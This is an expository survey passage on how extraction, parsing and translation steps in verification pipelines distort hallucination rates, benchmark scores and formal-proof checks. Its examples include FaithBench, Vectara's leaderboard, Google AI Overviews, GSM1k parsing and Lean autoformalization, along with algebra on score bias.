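True additions are harder to notice than false ones, but they still distort the score. The evidence supports three of the four statements in the passage about the Ostrey Bridge, for a score of 75%. If the extractor adds four true facts about the bridge that it learned in training, the evidence supports seven of eight claims and the score rises to 87.5%, although the passage is no more accurate.

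### True but unfaithful

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "hallucination". A *non-factual* statement conflicts with knowledge about the world, while an *unfaithful* statement departs from the text the model was given. If a passage states that water has a smell and the summary calls water odorless, the summary is factual but unfaithful.

FaithBench is a set of model-written summaries in which people marked and labeled each unfaithful phrase. The table applies their labels to made-up summaries of the bridge passage.

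| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The passage contradicts it | The bridge opened in 1952 |
| Extrinsic | The passage doesn't support or imply it, and it isn't true | The town closed the bridge for repairs in 1988 |
| Benign | It isn't in the passage, but general knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it | The flood may have weakened the eastern pier, one of the columns that hold up the bridge |
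| Questionable | People disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The bridge crosses a river |

The river is questionable because a flood and a pier suggest a river, but the bridge could also cross an estuary. FaithBench classes both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations as "unwanted". Most intrinsic hallucinations are distortions, while extrinsic hallucinations and benign additions are inventions.

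Explaining what a pier is may help a reader, and in that sense the addition is "benign". In a verification pipeline, the explanation becomes an extra supported claim that the writer of the passage never made.

The labels are also hard to apply when the summary is right and the passage is wrong. If the summary gives the bridge's length as 310 metres, it contradicts the passage, so the error looks intrinsic. But the figure is correct, and FaithBench doesn't count benign hallucinations as unwanted. An annotator who welcomed the correction could therefore label it benign, even though it removes the mistake a fact-checker should find.

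About half of the 11 annotators had published research on hallucination, yet in the first round of labelling their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for telling unwanted summaries from consistent ones, but 0.58 when they also had to agree on which summaries were questionable. Any measured rate of invention therefore depends partly on who does the labelling.

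### Where the added content comes from

A model that learned about a subject in training can fill in a name or date that the source left out, as in Metropolitansky and Larson's example of "NASA's Curiosity rover". Suppose the bridge passage mentions "the flood of 1987" and the extractor writes "the flood of April 1987". If the flood came in March, the judge will reject a claim that was correct before the extractor added the month.

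Extractors also add content when they guess at the meaning of ambiguous text. Some FaithBench passages combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, with the aim of making a model confuse them. The same problem occurs in ordinary text. If a passage mentions two engineers, Hale and Moreno, and later states that "the engineer" resigned, the extractor needs a name to write a claim that makes sense alone. If it writes "Hale resigned", the claim doesn't show that the name was a guess. Claimify avoids this by discarding sentences it can't resolve, but this omits their content.

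Requiring claims to make sense on their own can lead an extractor to add content. Liu and colleagues compared their extractor, TriQua, with VeriScore on long answers. Two judge models rated 98.0% and 96.8% of VeriScore's claims as self-contained, compared with 95.4% and 94.2% of TriQua's facts. But VeriScore did worse on entailment, and a manual inspection suggested that it sometimes added context with no basis in the source.

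On biographies, the two extractors had almost identical entailment rates. That fits the explanation, because a biography has one obvious subject and an extractor can usually replace "he" without guessing. But entailment rates alone can't measure the additions, because a claim that drops a hedge from the source also fails the test.

### When the extractor repairs the source

A model can also correct a mistake in the source without marking the change, as when the extractor gives the Ostrey Bridge's true length of 310 metres instead of the passage's 410. After this *silent correction*, the system searches for the corrected figure and retrieves the record that confirms it. The judge then correctly marks the claim as supported, and the passage passes even the strict test despite its error.

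Strictly speaking, this is a distortion, but like many inventions, it occurs because the model draws on its memory instead of the source.

Silent correction is harder to spot than omission. When the extractor drops the length, the passage has four statements and the list has three claims, so a careful reader might notice the gap. When the extractor corrects the length instead, the list still has four claims, and the evidence matches all of them. A reader can find the error only by comparing the claims with the passage, and an evaluating model that has also learned the true length may miss the difference.

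Silent corrections also always make a text look more accurate than it is, because they happen only where the text is wrong. Random errors in copying numbers, by contrast, would mostly turn true statements into false ones and make texts look worse. Corrections are most likely to hide errors about well-known subjects, where the model's memory is best. A model with a faulty memory can instead replace a true statement with a false one.

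FaithBench gives no separate rate for silent corrections, and its benign label could mix them with harmless explanations. A direct test would be to plant errors about both famous and obscure subjects in a text and count how many the extractor corrects.

### Vectara's leaderboard

There is more evidence about summaries. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023. Each model summarises the same collection of articles. Under the current prompt, it must use only the passage, avoid inference and internal knowledge, and keep the summary within 20% of the original length.

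Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that count as hallucinations, excluding articles that the summarising model declined to summarise. Vectara reports refusals separately, because a model could otherwise lower its rate by refusing the difficult articles.

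The original collection had 1,000 articles, with a median length of about 217 words. The best models' scores had become too close together, so in late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder collection of more than 7,700 articles. It covers fields such as law, medicine and finance, and some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up.

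Rates on the new collection were much higher. When the collection launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. These models have since had successors, so the figures describe late 2025, but they show that a more capable model was not necessarily a more faithful summariser and that telling a model to ignore its internal knowledge did not solve the problem.

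The leaderboard counts a summary as bad if it contains even one unsupported claim, so a rate of 10% does not mean that one claim in ten was unsupported. If a summary has 20 claims and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsupported, the summary has about a 10% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The leaderboard's figures are therefore compatible with the low error rates per claim that researchers have found for good claim extractors. The figures also combine inventions with contradictions, and they don't measure omissions.

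Vectara sells the detector that produces the ranking, so it has a commercial interest in the ranking. It also keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking the detector's individual decisions. To its credit, Vectara's own staff produced much of the published evidence on the detector's weaknesses, including FaithBench.

### Can a detector find the additions?

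Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from 660 summaries by ten models in the original Vectara collection. They chose articles whose summaries often got conflicting verdicts from five popular detectors, including GPT-4o and an open version of HHEM. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of acceptable summaries that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

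The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, scored only 57.7%, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%. Detectors do better than this in ordinary use, because the test cases were summaries on which five detectors disagreed. When two detectors disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, so this selection guarantees low scores for those five. GPT-4-Turbo wasn't one of them, but it may well score poorly on the same cases.

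*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) also tested detectors on more typical material. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents that a system has found for it.) On summaries from the RAGTruth dataset, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 85.1% with its best prompt, while the open version of HHEM reached 64.4% when it read whole summaries. HHEM is far smaller than GPT-4o, and Vectara's leaderboard now uses a stronger commercial version, but 64.4% is low enough to cast doubt on individual decisions.

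The ranking of models may be more reliable than the decisions. FaithBench's human labels put the ten models in roughly the same order as Vectara's leaderboard, but the order depends on what counts as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations, which appeared in 49% of its summaries. When they also counted questionable and benign ones, its rate rose to 84% and it tied for seventh. The broader count is more relevant when choosing a model to summarise texts before a fact-check, because even a helpful addition changes what the judge reads.

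Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge to improve on the weak detectors. It shows a judge model nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotators' notes on which phrases were hallucinated and why. The judge then decides whether a new summary is faithful. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best method without these examples. Both figures exclude the benign and questionable cases, which makes the task easier than the original FaithBench test.

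The detailed results show how FaithJudge handled each kind of summary.

| Human label | Summaries | Share that FaithJudge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

FaithJudge therefore passed 60% of the summaries whose worst fault was a benign addition. When Tamber and colleagues added a separate "benign" label, the judge applied it correctly to only 10 of the 84. That may be acceptable for ranking chatbots, but it is a serious weakness in a check on an extraction step.

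The method also needs human labels for several summaries of each article. A benchmark with fixed articles can reuse its labels for every new model, but a pipeline that receives a new text each time has no labels for it. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates on the FaithJudge leaderboard from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. These rates aren't comparable with those from Vectara's new collection because the articles differ.

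### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are model-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results and cite web pages as their basis. The cited pages correspond to the source in a verification pipeline, and the overview corresponds to the intermediate text. A person who reads only the overview depends on it as a judge depends on the intermediate text.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, producing 98,020 verdicts.

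| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction | Artemis II orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
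| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | 7.0% |

The label "omitted" is confusing because it means the overview includes something the pages leave out. Such a claim is an invention when the pages are the only source, even if AXS really does sell the tickets. Together, the last three labels cover 11.0% of the claims, and 58% of the overviews had at least one error.

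Some of these claims may have had support that the researchers couldn't see, because they did not collect the text of pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which many overviews cited. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, the total would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

Xu and colleagues treat 5.3% as a floor, but part of what remains could also be an artefact. Weather pages and lists of school closings often changed between the search and the collection of the page text, so a forecast that was accurate at the time could look wrong. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, were supported. That category made up fewer than 2% of the overviews, so removing it would lower the overall rate only slightly.

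Two annotators checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. However, they worked from the pages Grok had matched to each claim, so they might not have noticed support that Grok had missed on another page.

This study uses a decompose-then-verify pipeline, and the researchers also checked its extraction step. Grok extracted 1,379 claims from 100 overviews. The annotators found none that was unfaithful to its overview, although the prompt told Grok to replace pronouns with full names, which can lead to additions. Twelve claims still didn't make sense on their own. The main problem was omission, as Grok missed 273 facts, or about one in six.

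The 11.0% therefore covers only the claims that Grok extracted. The overall figure would stay the same if the missing facts were unsupported at the same rate, and would rise to about 13% if they were unsupported twice as often.

The same check provides some indirect evidence about silent correction. If Grok had repaired a mistake in an overview, the resulting claim would have been unfaithful, and the annotators found none. But at the study's overall rate, only about 37 of the 1,379 claims would contradict a cited page, so Grok had few mistakes to repair. An extractor that corrected 8% of such mistakes would still leave all 37 untouched about one time in twenty. Many of the searches also concerned news from the spring of 2026, which was probably too recent for Grok to have learned in training.

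## Parsing: answers, database records and formal statements

In parse-then-grade pipelines, the intermediate text has a fixed format, such as a number, a set of database fields or a logical formula, so the later check can be exact or nearly exact. Wrong verdicts in these pipelines usually come from the *parser*, the program or model that did the extraction.

### Finding the answer in a reply

In benchmark grading, the parser must often find the final answer in several paragraphs of text before a program compares it with the answer key. Rule-based parsers use regular expressions (search patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter) and usually try strict patterns before loose ones. A model can also extract the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses both methods for multiple-choice questions. It first searches for the letter with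 five patterns, then has GPT-4o-mini read the question and the reply and return its own letter. It uses the rule-based result only if the model returns nothing.

Loose patterns can extract answers that a reply doesn't contain. According to *ABCD* (2026), the grading code for MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, falls back on any letter from A to J that stands alone. Because "I" is an English word, a reply that ends with "I am not sure" could count as a choice of option I. The extraction step would then have invented an answer, even though it didn't use a language model.

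Rules can distort answers too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for a multilingual mathematics test that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses full stops to separate thousands, so the parser would turn "3.000", meaning three thousand, into 3. The model would then seem worse at mathematics in German than in English.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorised GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They commissioned 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and graded the replies with standard software that took the last number in each reply as the answer. If a model gave the right answer and then mentioned another number, the software marked it wrong. It also rejected "24.0" when the key had 24. For 11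 of the models, people then extracted the answers by hand. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Score, automatic extraction | Score, human extraction | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.825 | 0.952 | 8th to 1st |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.951 | Stays 2nd |
| GPT-4o | 0.928 | 0.949 | 1st to 3rd |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.744 | 0.933 | 10th to 4th |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.895 | 0.901 | Joint 3rd to joint 7th |

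At least 72% of the Claude 3 Opus answers that the software marked wrong were therefore right. The models ended their replies in different ways, and the parser made this difference in style look like a difference in ability. The study's main finding hardly changed, because it depended on the gap between each model's scores on the two tests, and the parser had lowered both scores. Extracting the answers by hand changed that gap by at most 2.6 points.

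The problem persisted in 2026. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) prompted 36 open-weight models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and used rules to grade the replies on 15 tasks. It compared these grades with a larger model's labels, which matched human annotations 97.5% of the time. It also separated parsing failures, where the rules found no answer, from matching errors, where they found an answer but compared it wrongly with the key.

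| Model and task | Accuracy points lost | Parsing failures | Matching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, open-ended mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, open-ended mathematics | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers from a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |

Many matching errors happened because a model followed the format but wrote too much after "Final answer:". One could also attribute these errors to the parser, since a better one would have trimmed the answer. On multiple-choice tasks, the errors lowered Qwen3 32B's rank among the 36 models by about 18 places.

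Having a capable model compare the whole reply with the answer key avoids most of these errors. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rules matched the labels 68.0% of the time and Qwen3 14B 95.3%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did no better than the rules, at 65.9%, but training it for the task raised this to 82.0%. The labels came from a model doing the same task, which may slightly inflate the model-based graders' scores but would not account for the 27-point gap between Qwen3 14B and the rules.

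### What to do when the parser finds no answer

Some recent parsers seem very accurate. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), a benchmark of logic problems, used GPT-4o to extract each answer before a program graded it, and estimates that the extractor was 98–99% accurate. The estimate comes from a sample of 100 extracted answers, which GPT-4o compared with the full replies. GPT-4o flagged five, and a human reviewer found one clear error among them: a model had revised part of its answer midway, and the extractor had kept the old version. Another case was borderline, and in the other three the reply contradicted itself. However, the reviewer read only 10 of the 95 unflagged answers, and one error in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

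*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) reports a 98.7% success rate for a rule-based parser, based on 500 replies checked by hand. The parser tries up to four methods in order. The first looks for an answer inside a box, the format the prompt requests. It handled 68.4% of the replies and succeeded on 94.2% of those. The last method, which takes a number from the final lines, handled 4.2% of the replies and succeeded on 72.1% of those. The average success rate of the four methods, weighted by the share of replies each handled, is 91.6%, so it is unclear how the paper arrived at 98.7%.

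Even a good parser finds no answer in some replies, and studies treat these replies differently. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts them as wrong, on the grounds that following the required format is part of the task. *ABCD* replaces the missing answer with a random choice. Srivastava and colleagues exclude them from the accuracy calculation.

Suppose that the parser makes no other mistakes. Let *u* be the share of replies it cannot read, and *c* the share of all replies that it reads and finds correct. The true share of correct replies then lies between *c* and *c + u*. Counting unreadable replies as wrong gives *c*. Excluding them gives

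*c/(1 − u)*

which is the true share only if unreadable replies are correct as often as readable ones. A hand-checked sample of the unreadable replies would allow a statistical correction.

The two groups are probably not equally accurate. Srivastava and colleagues inspected the replies their parser failed on and found that 47% gave contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were broken output, such as one character repeated endlessly. A model that repeats one character hasn't solved the problem, so excluding that reply raises the model's score.

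An experiment in *LogicSkills* shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on two kinds of logic exercise and tested it on a third, selecting the conclusions that follow from a set of premises. Training made the model much less likely to select any conclusions at all.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a readable choice | 97.3% | 61.0% |
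| Accuracy, unreadable replies counted as wrong | 36.7% | 21.3% |
| Accuracy, unreadable replies excluded | 37.7% | 35.0% |

The second row alone would make it look as if training had badly damaged the model's logic. The model now often fails to answer, which the third row doesn't show.

Excluding replies that the parser cannot read can also favour one model over another. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of answers from two other models. On competition mathematics, the parser found an answer in 99.1% of Qwen2.5 32B's replies but only 93.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's, and the study excluded the rest. The two models' reported accuracies are 77.4% and 49.5%. If these cover only the readable replies, counting the others as wrong would lower them to 76.7% and 46.4%, so exclusion helps the weaker model more. The effect on the judges' own scores is probably small.

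A parser's validity checks can make the selection much worse. In the rules that Srivastava and colleagues published, the parser accepts an answer to a sorting problem only if it contains the original numbers in ascending order, and an answer to a division problem only if it is very close to the true result. Every wrong answer to these problems would then count as unreadable, and excluding unreadable answers would give a model 100% on both tasks. The software probably didn't apply the rules exactly as described. One model averaged only 12.8% over the 14 tasks, and two perfect scores alone would have produced an average of 14.3%.

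### Turning documents into database records

Companies also use models to turn documents into database records. A template lists the fields, such as the parties to a contract and its end date, and the model returns a value for each. Software can check that the value returned for the end date is a date, but not that it is the right date.

*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes such a system at the software company Box. In one example, a contract runs for 50 days from 2 February 2024 but doesn't state its end date. The model reasoned step by step and returned 24 March, which the study presents as correct. But 2024 was a leap year, so the date should be 23 March. The model's answer has the right format and looks plausible, so a reader can find the mistake only by going back to the contract and counting the days.

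The system's best ordinary set-up reached an F1 score of 0.84 on eight kinds of field in a public collection of contracts labelled by lawyers. On Box's own collection of leases, with more than 40 fields each, scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.48. Requiring the model to fill in a structured form raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the leases from 0.39 to 0.48 but made no difference to Gemini 1.5 Flash's. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

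To save money, the system gives the model only selected passages from each contract, and it left out some that contained the values to be extracted. When the researchers used the correct values to select the passages, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the contracts rose from 0.82 to 0.90.

They also added a second model as a grader. The grader received the extracted values and everything the extractor had received, including the document text. It scored each field and replaced values it judged wrong.

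| Share of values that match | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor and correct value | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Grader and correct value | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Grader and extractor | 86.3% | 78.4% |

The grader could make these corrections because it had the document. With only the extracted values, it could have rejected an impossible date, but it could not have replaced a plausible wrong date with the right one. The extractor had the document too, so access alone doesn't explain the improvement. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a proposed value is easier than finding one from scratch. That is plausible, but the grader was also a second attempt at the task. The study didn't compare it with a second extraction from scratch, so either the easier task or the extra attempt could explain the gain.

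The last row of the table shows that the grader and the extractor agreed on 86.3% of the values, but only 73.3% of the extractor's values were right, so the two models agreed on a wrong value in at least 13% of cases. A developer who treated this agreement as accuracy would overestimate the extractor's accuracy by 13 percentage points, or by 17 on hard cases. Box uses a grader to monitor its live service because privacy rules prevent it from logging customers' documents. The grader's scores there range from 100% for fields such as languages to 49.5% for ordinal numbers, and the higher scores may well overstate accuracy.

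### Translating a sentence into logic

Logical formulas allow the strictest check. A model translates sentences into formulas, and a program called a solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The solver's result is extremely reliable, but it applies only to the formulas.

Consider the sentence "Every bridge has an inspector who checks it". Let *Bx* mean that *x* is a bridge, *Iy* that *y* is an inspector, and *Cyx* that *y* checks *x*. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The correct translation is

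∀*x* (*Bx* → ∃*y* (*Iy* ∧ *Cyx*))

For every bridge, there is at least one inspector who checks it. A model might put the quantifiers in the wrong order:

∃*y* (*Iy* ∧ ∀*x* (*Bx* → *Cyx*))

This formula means that a single inspector checks every bridge. If a town has two bridges and a different inspector checks each one, the first formula is true and the second is false.

Suppose someone argues, "Every bridge has an inspector who checks it, so there is one inspector who checks every bridge." The argument is invalid, as the town with two inspectors shows. If the model mistranslates the premise into the same formula as the conclusion, the solver correctly reports that the conclusion follows, and the pipeline approves an invalid argument.

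*LogicSkills* measured how often models make translation errors. Ten models each translated 600 sentences, half in ordinary English and half with nonsense words such as "borogove", into logical formulas. A solver then checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the known correct one. OpenAI's o3 was right 95.3% of the time. On the English sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 76% of the time, GPT-4o 72% and Llama 3.1 8B 14%.

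The models produced 1,803 wrong translations. About half had structural faults, such as misplaced parentheses, that a program could detect. The other half, about 15% of all translations, were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, which a solver would have accepted without warning.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A formal statement that compiles is well formed, and a proof that Lean accepts establishes that statement, but neither result shows that the statement means the same as the original sentence.

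Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a separate test on 59 translations, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

Across eight translation systems, the share of statements that compiled was 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that passed. The gap was largest for the team's own agent, which used GPT-5.2 and could search for definitions and test its drafts in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed for only 57.7%. Human reviewers read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but did not pass, and judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. At least 27% of the agent's translations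 that compiled therefore stated the wrong theorem.

Feedback from Lean produced a larger increase in translations that compiled than any other tool, but nearly half of that increase came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. A model that rewrites a statement until the error messages stop can change the statement's meaning.

Newer models do much better. With a single attempt and no tools, GPT-5.2 produced translations that passed grading, also done by GPT-5.2, for only 21% of the statements. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each reached 83% with the same grader. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 translations by the later models that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2. The reviewing models classified only four as translation errors.

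This result calls for some caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Lean provides stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 was often wrong: it proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently. But the review covered only rejected translations, so it could not find incorrect translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

People also make these errors. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts check the human-written formal statements in two benchmarks for theorem-proving systems. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet. A system that proves one of the faulty statements has a valid proof of something other than the intended theorem.

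The original text can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements as false as written or missing context. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false. If a model corrects the statement while translating it, Lean may accept a proof of the corrected version, and the textbook's mistake goes unnoticed. The same silent correction can hide a wrong bridge length from a fact-checker.

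### Testing whether the translation is faithful

One common test is *back-translation*. A model turns the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a program or another model compares the result with the original. *Mathesis* (2025) compared this test with two others on human-labelled formal versions of Chinese university entrance exam problems. Precision is the share of accepted translations that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful translations that the test accepted.

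| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% |
| A model compares the sentence and the formal statement | 73% | 100% |
| LeanScorer, the study's own two-stage method | 94% | 89% |

Back-translation rejected half of the faithful translations, probably because the same theorem can be worded in many ways. The plain model judge accepted every faithful one, but more than a quarter of the translations it accepted were wrong.

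LeanScorer did less well when other researchers tested it. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own rule, which uses two judges, on 59 translations. Of the 47 that human reviewers considered faithful, LeanScorer accepted 36 and the two-judge rule accepted 44. Both methods had precision above 92%. Across the study, Gemini accepted almost 99% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the second judge seems to have contributed little.

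Another test compares separate translations of the same sentence. If Lean can prove that two formal statements imply each other, they are equivalent. This test would expose the quantifier error in the bridge example if only one translation had the quantifiers in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 expert-confirmed translations with 183 accepted translations of the same statements, which their agent had produced with different sets of tools. The proof search established equivalence for 113 of the 183 pairs (62%), including 67 written in noticeably different ways.

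The other 70 pairs remain undecided, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ. Agreement is weaker evidence when the translations come from similar systems. If two translations reverse the same quantifiers, Lean will prove them equivalent and both will be wrong. This experiment changed only the agent's tools, so the agreement would be weak evidence if the expert had not confirmed the first translation.

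*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests more directly for content that a model supplies from memory. The researchers change one number in a problem, have a model translate the edited version, and ask a judge whether the change appears in the Lean code. A model that recognises a famous problem may write the original number instead. The judge's instructions allow for different ways of writing the same value, such as 13/2 for 6.5.

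## How an extraction error changes the verdict

An extraction error can raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which facts it affects. The calculations below use simple algebra to show the direction. They count a fact as true if the evidence supports it and false otherwise. They start with a perfect judge and add the judge's own mistakes later.

### Omission

Suppose a source contains *N* checkable facts and a share *p* of them are true. With a faithful extraction, the score is *p*. Now let *k_T* be the share of true facts that the extractor keeps, and *k_F* the share of false facts that it keeps. The list then contains *N · p · k_T* true claims and *N · (1 − p) · k_F* false ones, so the score is

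*S = p · k_T / (p · k_T + (1 − p) · k_F)*

If the extractor drops true and false facts at the same rate, *k_T* and *k_F* cancel out and *S = p*. For example, if a source has 100 facts, 90 of them true, and the extractor keeps 87% of each kind, the expected score is still 90%, although on average 1.3 of the ten false facts never reach the judge.

If the extractor instead keeps 90% of the true facts and 60% of the false ones, the list has 81 true claims and 6 false ones. The score is 81/87, or 93.1%, and four errors are never checked. If the two rates were swapped, the score would fall to 54/63, or 85.7%.

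The extractors that gave 90% and 93.1% both kept 87 of the 100 facts, so a coverage figure can't distinguish them. With 87% coverage, this source could score anywhere from 88.5%, if all 13 missing facts are true, to 100%, if they include all ten false ones. Omission can therefore raise the score of an accurate text much further than it can lower it. Studies of coverage, such as Metropolitansky and Larson's, usually report one rate for all facts, so they don't show whether real extractors omit true or false facts at a higher rate.

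### Distortion and invention

Let *T* and *F* be the numbers of true and false claims left after omission, here 81 and 6. Distortion makes a share *d_T* of the true claims false and a share *d_F* of the false claims true. The number of true claims changes by

*F · d_F − T · d_T*

Random extraction errors usually lower an accurate text's score, because the text has many more true claims that could become false than false claims that could become true. Suppose a text has 81 true claims and 6 false ones, and the extractor makes 3 of the true claims false and corrects 1 of the false ones. False claims then change 4.5 times as often as true ones, but the score still drops from 93.1% (81/87) to 90.8% (79/87). For the score to rise, false claims would have to change more than 13.5 times as often as true ones.

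If the extractor invents *I* claims, of which a share *q* are true, the new score is (*T* + *qI*)/(*T* + *F* + *I*), using the updated values of *T* and *F*. This moves the score towards *q*, so invented claims raise it only if they are true more often than the claims already on the list. In the example, three invented claims, one of them true, bring the score to 80/90.

| Stage | True claims | False claims | Score |
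|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90 | 10 | 90.0% |
| After omission | 81 | 6 | 93.1% |
| After distortion | 79 | 8 | 90.8% |
| After invention | 80 | 10 | 88.9% |

The final score is only 1.1 points too low, and the number of false claims is correct. But only five of the ten false claims come from the source. The extractor created the other five, and five of the source's errors are missing from the list. A developer who uses the score to compare chatbots may not mind, but a writer who uses the list to correct the text would find half the mistakes and waste time on five that aren't there. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to do the whole check, reports a separate score for extraction. Both missing and unmatched claims lower that score, so they can't cancel out.

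In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that claims distorted or invented during extraction usually lower FActScore. They split biographies by 12 language models into claims with seven extractors, then removed every claim that the original sentence didn't support. FActScore rose in 80 of the 84 combinations of model and extractor.

The size of the rise is less reliable. With FActScore's own extractor, the average rose from 35.3% to 38.0%, but the filter removed only about 3% of the claims. If all the claims were pooled, removing that many would raise the score only to about 36.3%, even if the evidence supported none of them. But FActScore averages the scores of individual biographies, and the data include refusals in which a model said it had no information about the person. The filter probably removed every claim from some of these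 refusals, so their scores of zero no longer counted toward the average.

### An imperfect judge

Let *a* be the share of true claims that the judge accepts and *b* the share of false claims that it accepts. The reported score is

*R = a · S + b · (1 − S)*

The score is too high if the judge wrongly accepts more claims than it wrongly rejects, and too low if it wrongly rejects more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, finds that model-based judges usually lean towards accepting. On a set of mathematics problems, one judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Another judge accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

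A lenient judge can still produce a score that is too low. With *b* = 0.336 and *a* = 0.838, the 88.9% in the example becomes 78.2%, because the judge accepts about 3 of the 10 false claims but rejects 13 of the 80 true ones. Leniency raises the score when false claims are common. In *VetScore*, veterinary experts found almost half the claims unsupported by the cited excerpts, while some weaker judge models rejected only about 20%.

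The formula also multiplies any difference in *S* by *a − b*, which is about 0.5 here, so the 3.1 points gained through omission would appear as 1.6 in the reported score. Correcting for the judge's errors recovers *S*, the accuracy of the extracted list, not *p*, the accuracy of the source.

### Small error rates in long texts

If each claim has an independent chance *e* of distortion, a text with *n* claims contains at least one distorted claim with probability

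*1 − (1 − e)ⁿ*

At 1% per claim, this comes to 18% for a text with 20 claims. The next table adds two measured rates, 1 in 410 from Bouchard and colleagues and 10.9% for the extractor DnD. Both rates count distorted claims as well as invented ones.

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% (1 in 410) | 1.2% | 4.8% | 21.7% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
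| 10.9% | 43.8% | 90.1% | Over 99.9% |

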